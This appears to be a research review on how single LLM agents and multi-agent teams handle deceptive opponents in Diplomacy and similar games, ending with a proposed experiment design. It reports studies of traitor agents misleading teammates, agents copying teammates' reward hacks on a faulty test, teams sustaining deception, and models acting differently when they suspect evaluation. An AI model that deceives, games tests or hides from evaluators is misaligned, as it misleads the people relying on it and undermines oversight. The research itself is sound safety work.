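With one misled agent, the team was fairly accurate because the other two outnumbered it, an effect Becker and colleagues call dilution. Misled agents weren't unusually persuasive, but they disagreed with the others more often. Other agents adopted a misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misled agent spoke last, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first.

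If everyone on France's team reads England's messages, the last row is the relevant one, and discussion might help. Even after discussion, though, teams in which all three agents had read the passage were 16 to 45 points less accurate than one agent that had not. The debates also used roughly ten times as many tokens as the votes, so the comparison did not control for token use.

A simpler defence, a sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable, worked about as well. When all three agents had read the passage, the warning raised the accuracy of debates that ended in a vote by up to 18 points, and it did not significantly lower accuracy when the information was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy. Becker and colleagues think the list came too late, because the other agents had already stated their answers.

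The agents in this experiment were given misleading passages, with no opponent trying to deceive them. An opponent in Diplomacy can answer an objection or try a different lie. For the debates, the researchers used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading, so a typical falsehood would probably do less harm.

### One player split into parts

Researchers who want a player to resist deceptive opponents have often divided its thinking into steps. In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built a Diplomacy player that follows the same steps each turn. It identifies its allies and enemies and what they want, sets a short-term goal, and compares that goal with similar situations from earlier games. It then negotiates before choosing its orders.

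During negotiation, Richelieu assesses whether the other player is lying by comparing the message with the goal it has inferred for that player, searching its memory for similar cases, and considering a score for the player's past honesty. If England promises support but Richelieu has inferred that England wants Brest, it has a reason to doubt the promise.

Guan and colleagues describe Richelieu as a single agent, and each step prompts the same language model, so it is not a team as defined here. They tested its parts by adding them one at a time, in games with three copies of Richelieu and four of Cicero. A "defeat" means the player was eliminated or another player won outright.

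| Parts included | Wins | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Adding a model of the other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Adding short-term goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Adding the negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Adding reflection on past experience | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Adding experience from games against itself | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Short-term goals helped most. The negotiation steps, which include the check for lies, raised the win rate by only half a percentage point. That could easily be chance if Guan and colleagues ran about 1,000 games, their usual number. The steps also reduced defeats by eight percentage points, which is too large a drop to be chance, but they determine what Richelieu writes and whether it tries to deceive others as well. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from catching lies.

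Cicero is also a weak test of resistance to lies because it seldom broke promises about its immediate moves. Richelieu scored about 10% higher than Cicero both in games with messages and in games without them, which suggests that its advantage came mostly from planning.

In *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach for Avalon, a hidden-role game. The good players try to complete a series of quests, while the evil players, who know one another, try to join the quest teams and sabotage the quests. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but must hide this knowledge or risk assassination.

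The recursive contemplation method has the model guess everyone's role, reason privately and draft a speech. The model then predicts how players on each side would react to the draft, and revises it. This method, too, prompts one model several times instead of using a team.

In one game, an evil player argued that a quest team should include an evil member for the sake of balance. An agent that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning accepted this, while one that used recursive contemplation saw through it. The win rates show how much the method depends on the opponent:

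| Good players | Evil players | Good side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | 15.0% |
| Recursive contemplation | Step-by-step reasoning | apparently 83.3% |
| Recursive contemplation | Recursive contemplation | 19.4% |

(Wang and colleagues give 83.3% as the method's success rate in a comparison of speaking styles, and the side and opponents are inferred from their other experiments.)

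Nearly all the benefit disappeared when the liars used the method too. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method helps honest players more than deceptive ones, because evil's win rate also fell, from 85.0% to 70.6%. They may be right, but liars using the method still won most games. Detecting lies can't account for all of the good side's gains against weaker opponents, because the method also helps players such as Merlin hide what they know. The method also makes more model calls than step-by-step reasoning, so extra computation could explain part of the improvement.

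A checker that works differently from the player might share fewer of the player's blind spots. CTRL-D, which relies partly on Cicero's value function, is one candidate, but Wongkamjan and colleagues did not test it as part of a team playing against liars.

### When the deceiver is on the team

A larger team also has more members who could be deceivers. Suppose an honest agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and a team of three decides by majority vote but includes one traitor who always votes for the wrong answer. The team is right only if both honest members are, which happens 0.8² = 64% of the time, less often than one honest agent working alone. With four honest members and one traitor, the team needs at least three of the four to be right, which happens about 82% of the time. These figures assume that the honest agents' errors are independent and that the traitor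 doesn't persuade anyone.

A real traitor can persuade the other agents on its team. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one of three agents in a debate had instructions to convince the others of a wrong answer. With GPT-3.5, the team's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first round and the last, depending on the questions. With GPT-4o, the change ranged from −6 to +9 points, so the stronger model was much harder to persuade, even though the traitor was stronger too.

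Longer debates didn't help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger teams were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round. Amayuelas and colleagues also warned the honest agents that one of the others might be an adversary. This helped some models but not all.

The damage also depends on how the team is organised. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent introduce subtle errors in six existing systems for programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

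| Structure | How agents communicate | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others who also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The agent at the top of a hierarchy usually sees several versions of the answer, so it can reject a bad one, while the next agent in a linear system may have no other version to compare it with. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison included only two systems of each kind, and the faulty agents had different jobs. The faulty agent wrote the code in both linear systems but was one of two debaters in one of the hierarchies.

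Without a faulty member, the teams scored about five points higher than a single agent. One faulty member could remove that advantage or leave the team worse off. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025), several models draft answers and another combines them. One strong deceptive model among them made the result worse than if the combining model had worked alone.

Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance by telling agents to challenge the messages they received and adding an inspector that corrected messages. The inspector intervened while the team was still working, which may be why it succeeded when the late checker used by Becker and colleagues did not. However, it looked for errors in tasks such as programming, where errors are easier to identify than a false promise in a negotiation.

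### When the liar is a witness

A deceptive member does the most harm when it has information the others need. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents different parts of a story about an object that moves several times. No agent saw every move, but together they could work out where the object ended up. In one story, Hannah and Lucas both see a turnip arrive in the green pantry. In the deceptive version, Hannah claims it later moved to a green bottle.

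The researchers ran 120 such stories with teams of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. When everyone was honest, at least three of the other four agents settled on the right place in 72.5% of runs, compared with 14.2% when one witness lied. Grok did best when the witnesses were honest and worst when one lied, so skill at combining information did not protect it from deception.

Some of these failures may be reasonable. An invented later move can be consistent with everything an honest witness saw, and an agent with no reason to suspect Hannah could sensibly believe her. But honest agents also helped the lie spread by repeating and defending it after the liar had left. In runs with GPT-5.5, the team found the right place in 93 of 120 stories when the would-be liar left before the discussion and said nothing, but in only 37 when the liar made its false statement and then left.

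Yan and colleagues then added three observers who had seen none of the events. When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true one did not increase. The observers made the team more cautious without helping it find the truth. Caution might be enough for France, which only has to doubt England's promise to keep a unit in Brest, but it could also lose France an honest ally.

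*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports a similar problem in groups of GPT-4.1 agents discussing news articles. When one member was malicious, its misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs. Only 12.6% of the groups that picked up the misinformation early had dropped it by the end.

### Cheating that spreads

Team members can also copy bad behaviour that they recognise as bad. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told them to report any task they couldn't complete and not to tailor their code to the tests. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

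GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Nobody had deceived these agents, since they could read both the rule and the code. The result still matters for deception because a team relies on its honest members to object when another member misbehaves.

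Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one cheated too. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, and 82% did if that cheat was marked as accepted.

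Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. No submission was marked as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. These experiments did not include punishment, which worked against the deviators in Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy games.

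The choice of model mattered more than any of these measures. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Teams may also be more likely to deceive others. *When Agents Collude* (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems using seven models, and counted how often they kept up a deception under further questioning. With a prompt to be ethical, the rate was 7% for single agents and 37% for multi-agent systems. With a "ruthless" prompt, it was 60% and 83%. Part of the difference could come from having more agents. If five agents each deceived 7% of the time, independently, at least one would do so in 30% of runs.

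## How should a test against deceptive opponents be designed?

A good test would measure how much the win rates of a single agent and a team each drop when their opponents are deceptive rather than honest. Detecting a ten-point difference between the two drops would require about 620 games for each combination of player and opponents. Duffy and colleagues used 20 games per model in their Diplomacy benchmark. This test is an original proposal that nobody has run, although most of its parts come from published studies.

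### The two players

The tested player controls one power in full-press Diplomacy, either as a single agent or as a team of three. In the team, one agent negotiates, one assesses the other powers' promises and one writes the orders. The single agent and the team use the same model and have the same spending limit per turn, with fixed prices for reading and writing text.

The single agent needs a productive way to use its budget, because Tran and Kiela's single agents often stopped well short of their limits. It could assess each promise several times and adopt the majority judgment before writing its orders.

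The single agent and the team should get the same advice about deception. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, a one-sentence warning worked about as well as discussion between agents, so a team could do better just because only it was warned. Every team member should also read every message from the other powers. Otherwise the team might seem to resist deception only because some members never saw the lie.

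### The four kinds of opponent

The other six powers share one model and one set of instructions for choosing moves. They differ only in how they treat promises to the player under test.

| Opponents | When they make a promise | When they submit orders |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | They plan to keep it | The software rejects any order that breaks it |
| Deviators | They plan to keep it | They break it if that gains more than a set amount |
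| Liars | For some promises, they have already planned to do something else | They carry out their plan |
| Mixed | Two of each kind, assigned to powers at random | Each follows the rule for its kind |

Each opponent has to choose a plan before it writes a message, and it records every promise both in words and in the notation used for orders. The software can then check whether a promise contradicted the plan the opponent had when it made the promise.

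Liars should break promises about as often as deviators do, so that the number of broken promises alone can't explain a difference in results. Kramár and colleagues' deviators never chose a promise to set up an attack, but a liar can, for example by persuading France to leave Brest empty.

The opponents should be honest with one another in every condition. If six deceptive opponents also lied to each other, they would coordinate badly, and the player under test might do better against them than against honest opponents.

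The most informative condition mixes honest and deceptive opponents, because only then does a player benefit from telling them apart. If all six opponents lie, a player can stay safe by trusting none of them, and it loses nothing by trusting everyone when all six are honest. The player should not know which condition it is in.

### Comparing losses, not just scores

Let *S* be a player's average result, such as its win rate. The loss to deception is

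*L* = *S*(honest opponents) − *S*(deceptive opponents),

and the quantity of interest is the interaction,

*I* = *L*(single agent) − *L*(team).

A positive *I* means that deception hurts the single agent more. Here is an invented example:

| | Honest opponents | Liars | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent wins | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Team wins | 28% | 23% | 5 points |

The interaction is 10 points in the team's favour, but the single agent still wins more often against liars, so it is the better choice for a game full of them. Also, if a team rarely wins against honest opponents, its win rate may fall only slightly against liars even if it believes every lie. Researchers should therefore publish all four averages along with the interaction.

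### Controls

Each player should play all seven Diplomacy powers equally often. Duffy and colleagues always tested models as France, but a team that defends France well might play Austria badly, since Austria has more neighbours. Both players should also face the same opponents, as the informed models did in Casey and colleagues' game with the deadly room.

The opponents should run on an open model that the researchers store themselves, because companies can change a model during a study without changing its name. Casey and colleagues used commercial models through a service that did not disclose the sampling settings, and they warn that a replication might use different settings.

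A no-press condition, in which no messages are sent, would show how much of the difference between the tested players is tactical. Opponents can't make promises without messages, so all four kinds play identically and each tested player needs only one extra set of games. If the team also does worse than the single agent in these games, its problem is reading the map or choosing orders rather than trusting the wrong opponents.

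Researchers also have to check that the honest opponents are honest and the liars lie, because instructions alone would not ensure this. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, and an auditor model checked the agent's claims against it. Even when the instructions didn't mention deception, the agents made at least one false claim in 80% to 94% of sessions, depending on the models and the format.

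Permission to deceive made the agents lie more but did not help them win. In single proposals by GPT-5, the share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%, while its win rate rose only from 6% to 8%. In longer dialogues, permission lowered the win rate in six of the seven pairings tested and did not raise it in the other. An experiment that compared "honest" with "deceptive" instructions might therefore compare agents that lie often with agents that lie slightly more often and less convincingly. For this reason, the software in this design enforces the honest opponents' promises and records the liars' plans.

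Finally, the whole experiment should use at least three wordings of the players' instructions. Duffy and colleagues raised one model's wins from three in ten to nine in ten by rewording its prompt. If an interaction changes direction between wordings, it would reflect the prompts rather than the teams.

### Who believed what?

Win rates can't show why a player lost. Three further measures would help:

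- **False promises believed:** the share of lies on which the player relied.
- **True promises doubted:** the share of sincere promises that it treated as probably false.
- **The player's own lies:** the share of its promises that contradicted its plan when it made them.

The software could measure a player's beliefs without influencing the game by copying the player's state after each round of negotiation and asking the copy how likely each promise is to be kept. The player's orders are a second measure. If France sends its army away from Brest only in runs that include England's promise, it relied on that promise, even if the copy said the promise was unlikely to be kept.

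The first two measures are useful only together, since a player can avoid believing lies by doubting everything. The Llama judge that Wongkamjan and colleagues tested caught more than half of the lies, but a player that followed its advice would have turned away nearly half of its honest partners.

Some lies also do more harm than others. France can lose a home centre by believing a lie about Brest, but little harm comes from believing one about an empty sea. Researchers could estimate the harm from each false promise by playing on from the same position twice, once with the player's actual orders and once with the orders it would have given without the promise.

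The test should measure the player's own lies, because a team might protect itself by betraying others first. That could improve its results but make it a worse representative for anyone who wants honest dealing. To detect these lies, the software would have to prompt a copy of the player for its plan before each message, and a judge model would have to extract the promises from ordinary language. Experienced Diplomacy players should check a sample of the judge's labels, because the judge's labels in Duffy and colleagues' study were only moderately consistent when repeated.

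### Replaying single decisions

Full games are an inefficient way to measure belief, since many turns contain no important promise. Replaying critical positions, as Duffy and colleagues did, would be much more efficient. Researchers could take 200 positions with a false promise and 200 with a true one from recorded games, then give all 400 to both players.

The opponents' promises should come from real play. If researchers instead wrote one message and used it in the same position with two different hidden plans, the player would see the same thing both times and could not tell the lie from the truth, however skilled it was.

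Giving both players the same positions also reduces noise, because some lies are more convincing than others for any player. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for such paired comparisons. With 5% significance and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the smallest difference that *n* positions can reliably detect is

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + 2σ²/*K*) / *n*).

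Here *K* is the number of times each player replays each position, σ² is the random variation between replays, and ω² measures how much the gap between the players varies from one position to another. Suppose the chance of believing a lie is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across positions, and the two players' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Then σ² is 1/6 and ω² is 1/12. (Miller uses 1/9 for ω² in a similar example, but his own formula gives 1/12.)

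| Positions | Replays per player | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 12.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 7.7 points |
| 200 | 10 | 6.8 points |
| 400 | 5 | 5.4 points |

Doubling the number of positions helps more than going from five replays of each to ten, although both require twice as many runs, because replays of the same position are not independent evidence about lies in general. Positions from the same game are not independent either, so each should come from a different game. Miller found that ignoring such groupings can make a margin of error look a third of its true size.

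Testing single decisions can't replace playing full games, however. A player that believes England once may learn from the betrayal and never trust England again, and only a long game would show that.

### How many games?

Suppose a player wins 30% of its games against honest opponents and 20% against liars. The number of games needed in each condition to detect that difference, again with 5% significance and 80% power, is

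*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

With only 20 games in each condition, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 11%.

The interaction needs more games because it combines four uncertain win rates instead of two. If the single agent drops from 30% to 20% and the team stays at 30%, the calculation becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.21) / 0.1² ≈ 620.

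Rounding up to 623 allows 89 games with each of the seven powers. With two players and four kinds of opponent, the experiment would take 4,984 games, plus the no-press games. If the estimated interaction were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −7 to +7 points, so even this many games could not rule out a modest benefit from teamwork.

Researchers can test three interactions by comparing honest opponents with deviators, liars or a mixed group. Testing all three makes a false positive more likely. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a standard correction for this (Holm's method), which requires the smallest of the three p-values to be below 0.05/3. Planning for that limit would raise the number of games needed to about 830 per combination. Researchers would need fewer games if they named one main comparison in advance, preferably the one with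 the mixed group, and treated the other two as exploratory.

Using Duffy and colleagues' game score instead of wins would also require fewer games, because the score distinguishes a narrow defeat from an early elimination. If their published margins are 95% intervals, as their p-values suggest, their two best models' scores had a standard deviation of about 7 or 8 points across games. Detecting an interaction of 3 points would then take about 200 games per combination. But a difference in score is harder to interpret than a difference in wins, since 3 points could mean three more supply centres or a win three years earlier.

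### What would it cost?

Duffy and colleagues spent $15 to $250 on 20 games, depending on the model, or $0.75 to $12.50 per game. At those prices, 4,984 games would cost about $3,700 to $62,000.

The real cost could be much higher. The six opponents were always small, cheap models, so nearly all of the $12.50 went on o3, the one expensive player. If all seven players were as expensive as o3, a game would cost about $83 and the experiment over $400,000. A team and a single agent with a matching budget would also each use more text than one ordinary player.

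The replays are a sensible place to start. If each of two players replays 400 positions five times, that makes 4,000 replays. Duffy and colleagues ran 120 for less than $10, so 4,000 would cost under about $330 with similar small models. If both players believe the same lies and doubt the same truths in the replays, a large interaction in full games is less likely, and researchers might decide to run only the mixed condition.

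### The model or the game?

Even a precise result might depend on how the researchers set up the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which language models played two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. In the first version, the players chose their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one country got additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that country an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

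Payne reported tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulated crises. Others have attributed such escalation to training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may cause it instead. If so, they argue, earlier studies measured the harness rather than the model.

They ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot settle the question. Their game differed from Payne's in both the objective and the form of the moves, which players wrote freely instead of choosing from a menu. They propose varying these two features separately over a few hundred runs with one fixed model, which should be enough to detect effects as large as the ones in dispute. With 100 runs in each of the four combinations, researchers could detect a difference of about 14 points due to the objective alone, but an interaction between the two changes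 would have to be about 28 points to be detected.

The same doubt applies to deception in Diplomacy. Telling a player to win at all costs could make it ignore warnings, and telling it to survive could make it distrust everyone. Researchers could add a second objective to the proposed experiment, such as holding as many centres as possible, to see whether the interaction still appears.

League and Dawson also point out that running one model many times makes its average more precise but cannot reveal a bias present in every run. In this experiment, 4,984 games against one opponent model would measure precisely how well the players handle that model's lies, but another model might lie in a style that fools the team more often. It would be better to divide the games among several opponent models, even if the results for each were less precise.

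A model may also recite what it learned in training instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation was. Much has been written about Diplomacy, so a model might distrust Italy because strategy articles advise it. Repeating some games with invented country names and a redrawn map would help show whether the player is responding to what its opponents do.

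### Would the players know it was a test?

Agents might well recognize that they are being tested, even if their messages never mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this recognition inside six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They measured the average difference in the model's internal activations between the two kinds of prompt, then checked whether this difference also separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test.

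The internal measure reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, where 0.5 is chance. But a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The internal measure also barely predicted which replies would mention a test, with a correlation of at most 0.19.

The evidence from the models' activations is moderate, because the measure did worse than chance at some layers and the researchers report the best layer. Test questions also differ from ordinary conversation in style and subject. Still, the measure probably captures something relevant, because pushing the activations towards the "evaluation" side made three of the models (Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models) talk more about being evaluated.

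Telling the players that the game is real might not convince them. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told models that they were in normal use and then asked whether they were being evaluated. The models answered yes in 15% to 55% of cases. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. The rate was also 9 to 31 points higher for versions of models that reason before answering than for ordinary versions.

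Researchers disagree about how a model's suspicion that it is being tested would bias the results. Casey and colleagues expect a suspicious model to deceive less, so they regard their deception rates as conservative. Baek and colleagues suggest that a model might instead misbehave because it senses that researchers are hoping for something interesting. They could not distinguish this from deliberate scheming by examining a model's internal features. Until someone can, researchers can't safely treat a deception rate from a game as either a minimum or a maximum.

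In the proposed experiment, a player that suspects it is being tested could also become more alert to lies. This would matter less if it affected the team and the single agent equally, but it may affect the team more, because having an agent assigned to assess promises strongly hints at what the researchers are studying. At the end of each game, the researchers could ask the copies that report on beliefs what they think the game was for. Their answers would be imperfect, but a large difference between the team and the single agent would be a sign that suspicion may have skewed the comparison.

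*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by an artificial environment from suspicion caused by the task itself, which would also arise in real use. It argues that a test can still represent real use if the tasks are the same. A Diplomacy test can therefore represent real use for an agent built to play Diplomacy online, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that buys supplies for a company, because that agent's real task is different.

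### From Diplomacy to other negotiations

The best reason to expect some transfer comes from attempts to make models more honest. Casey and colleagues tested two interventions that came from work on scenarios in which models report on themselves. Both had already reduced deception in an honesty test and in Among Us, and both then worked in the game with the deadly room. This suggests that their effect on a model is not specific to one game.

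But this is evidence about a model's own honesty, not its ability to resist other people's lies. All of these settings were also tests. The same models had different results in Four Bridges and DecepEval, which showed that the original rate of deception in one setting can be a poor predictor of the rate in another. A treatment can work in several settings even if this is true.

Ying and colleagues report nearly the opposite for strategies that agents write for themselves. After a round of bidding, their agents revised their own instructions. Deceptive strategies carried over to new kinds of contract better than honest ones, which often failed outside their original context. This is a narrow form of transfer, because the new tasks were still competitions for contracts, with GPT-4o as both the client and the auditor. If the result holds more widely, lying learned in a game may carry over to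 other settings more easily than fair dealing.

Lies will also be more or less frequent outside the game. Suppose a player doubts 80% of false promises and 20% of true ones. If a quarter of promises are false, as they might be in the mixed condition, 43% of its doubts are mistaken. If only 1% are false, as might be true of a company's regular suppliers, 96% of its doubts are mistaken. A team that wins in Diplomacy by being suspicious could therefore cause problems in ordinary business. Business also has protections that Diplomacy lacks, such as enforceable contracts and the chance to check a claim with someone else.

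Stronger evidence would come from predicting behaviour in real use and then checking the prediction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they compared these rates with those in real use. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

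Replays of real conversations correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But one prediction was too low by a factor of 21, and for the newest model the replays were not clearly more accurate than a forecast of no change. Since even replays of real conversations can miss by that much, a win rate in a board game should not be used to forecast how often an agent will fall for fraud.

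Researchers could apply the same method to deception by collecting records of real negotiations in which a claim later proved false, along with similar ones in which the claims were true. They would first use the Diplomacy results to predict whether the team or the single agent will believe fewer of the false claims, and by how much. The team and the single agent would then read each negotiation up to the moment of decision and choose whether to rely on the claim. A correct prediction would be the first direct evidence that the game measures something useful outside it, and a wrong one would show that it doesn't, at least for that kind of negotiation.
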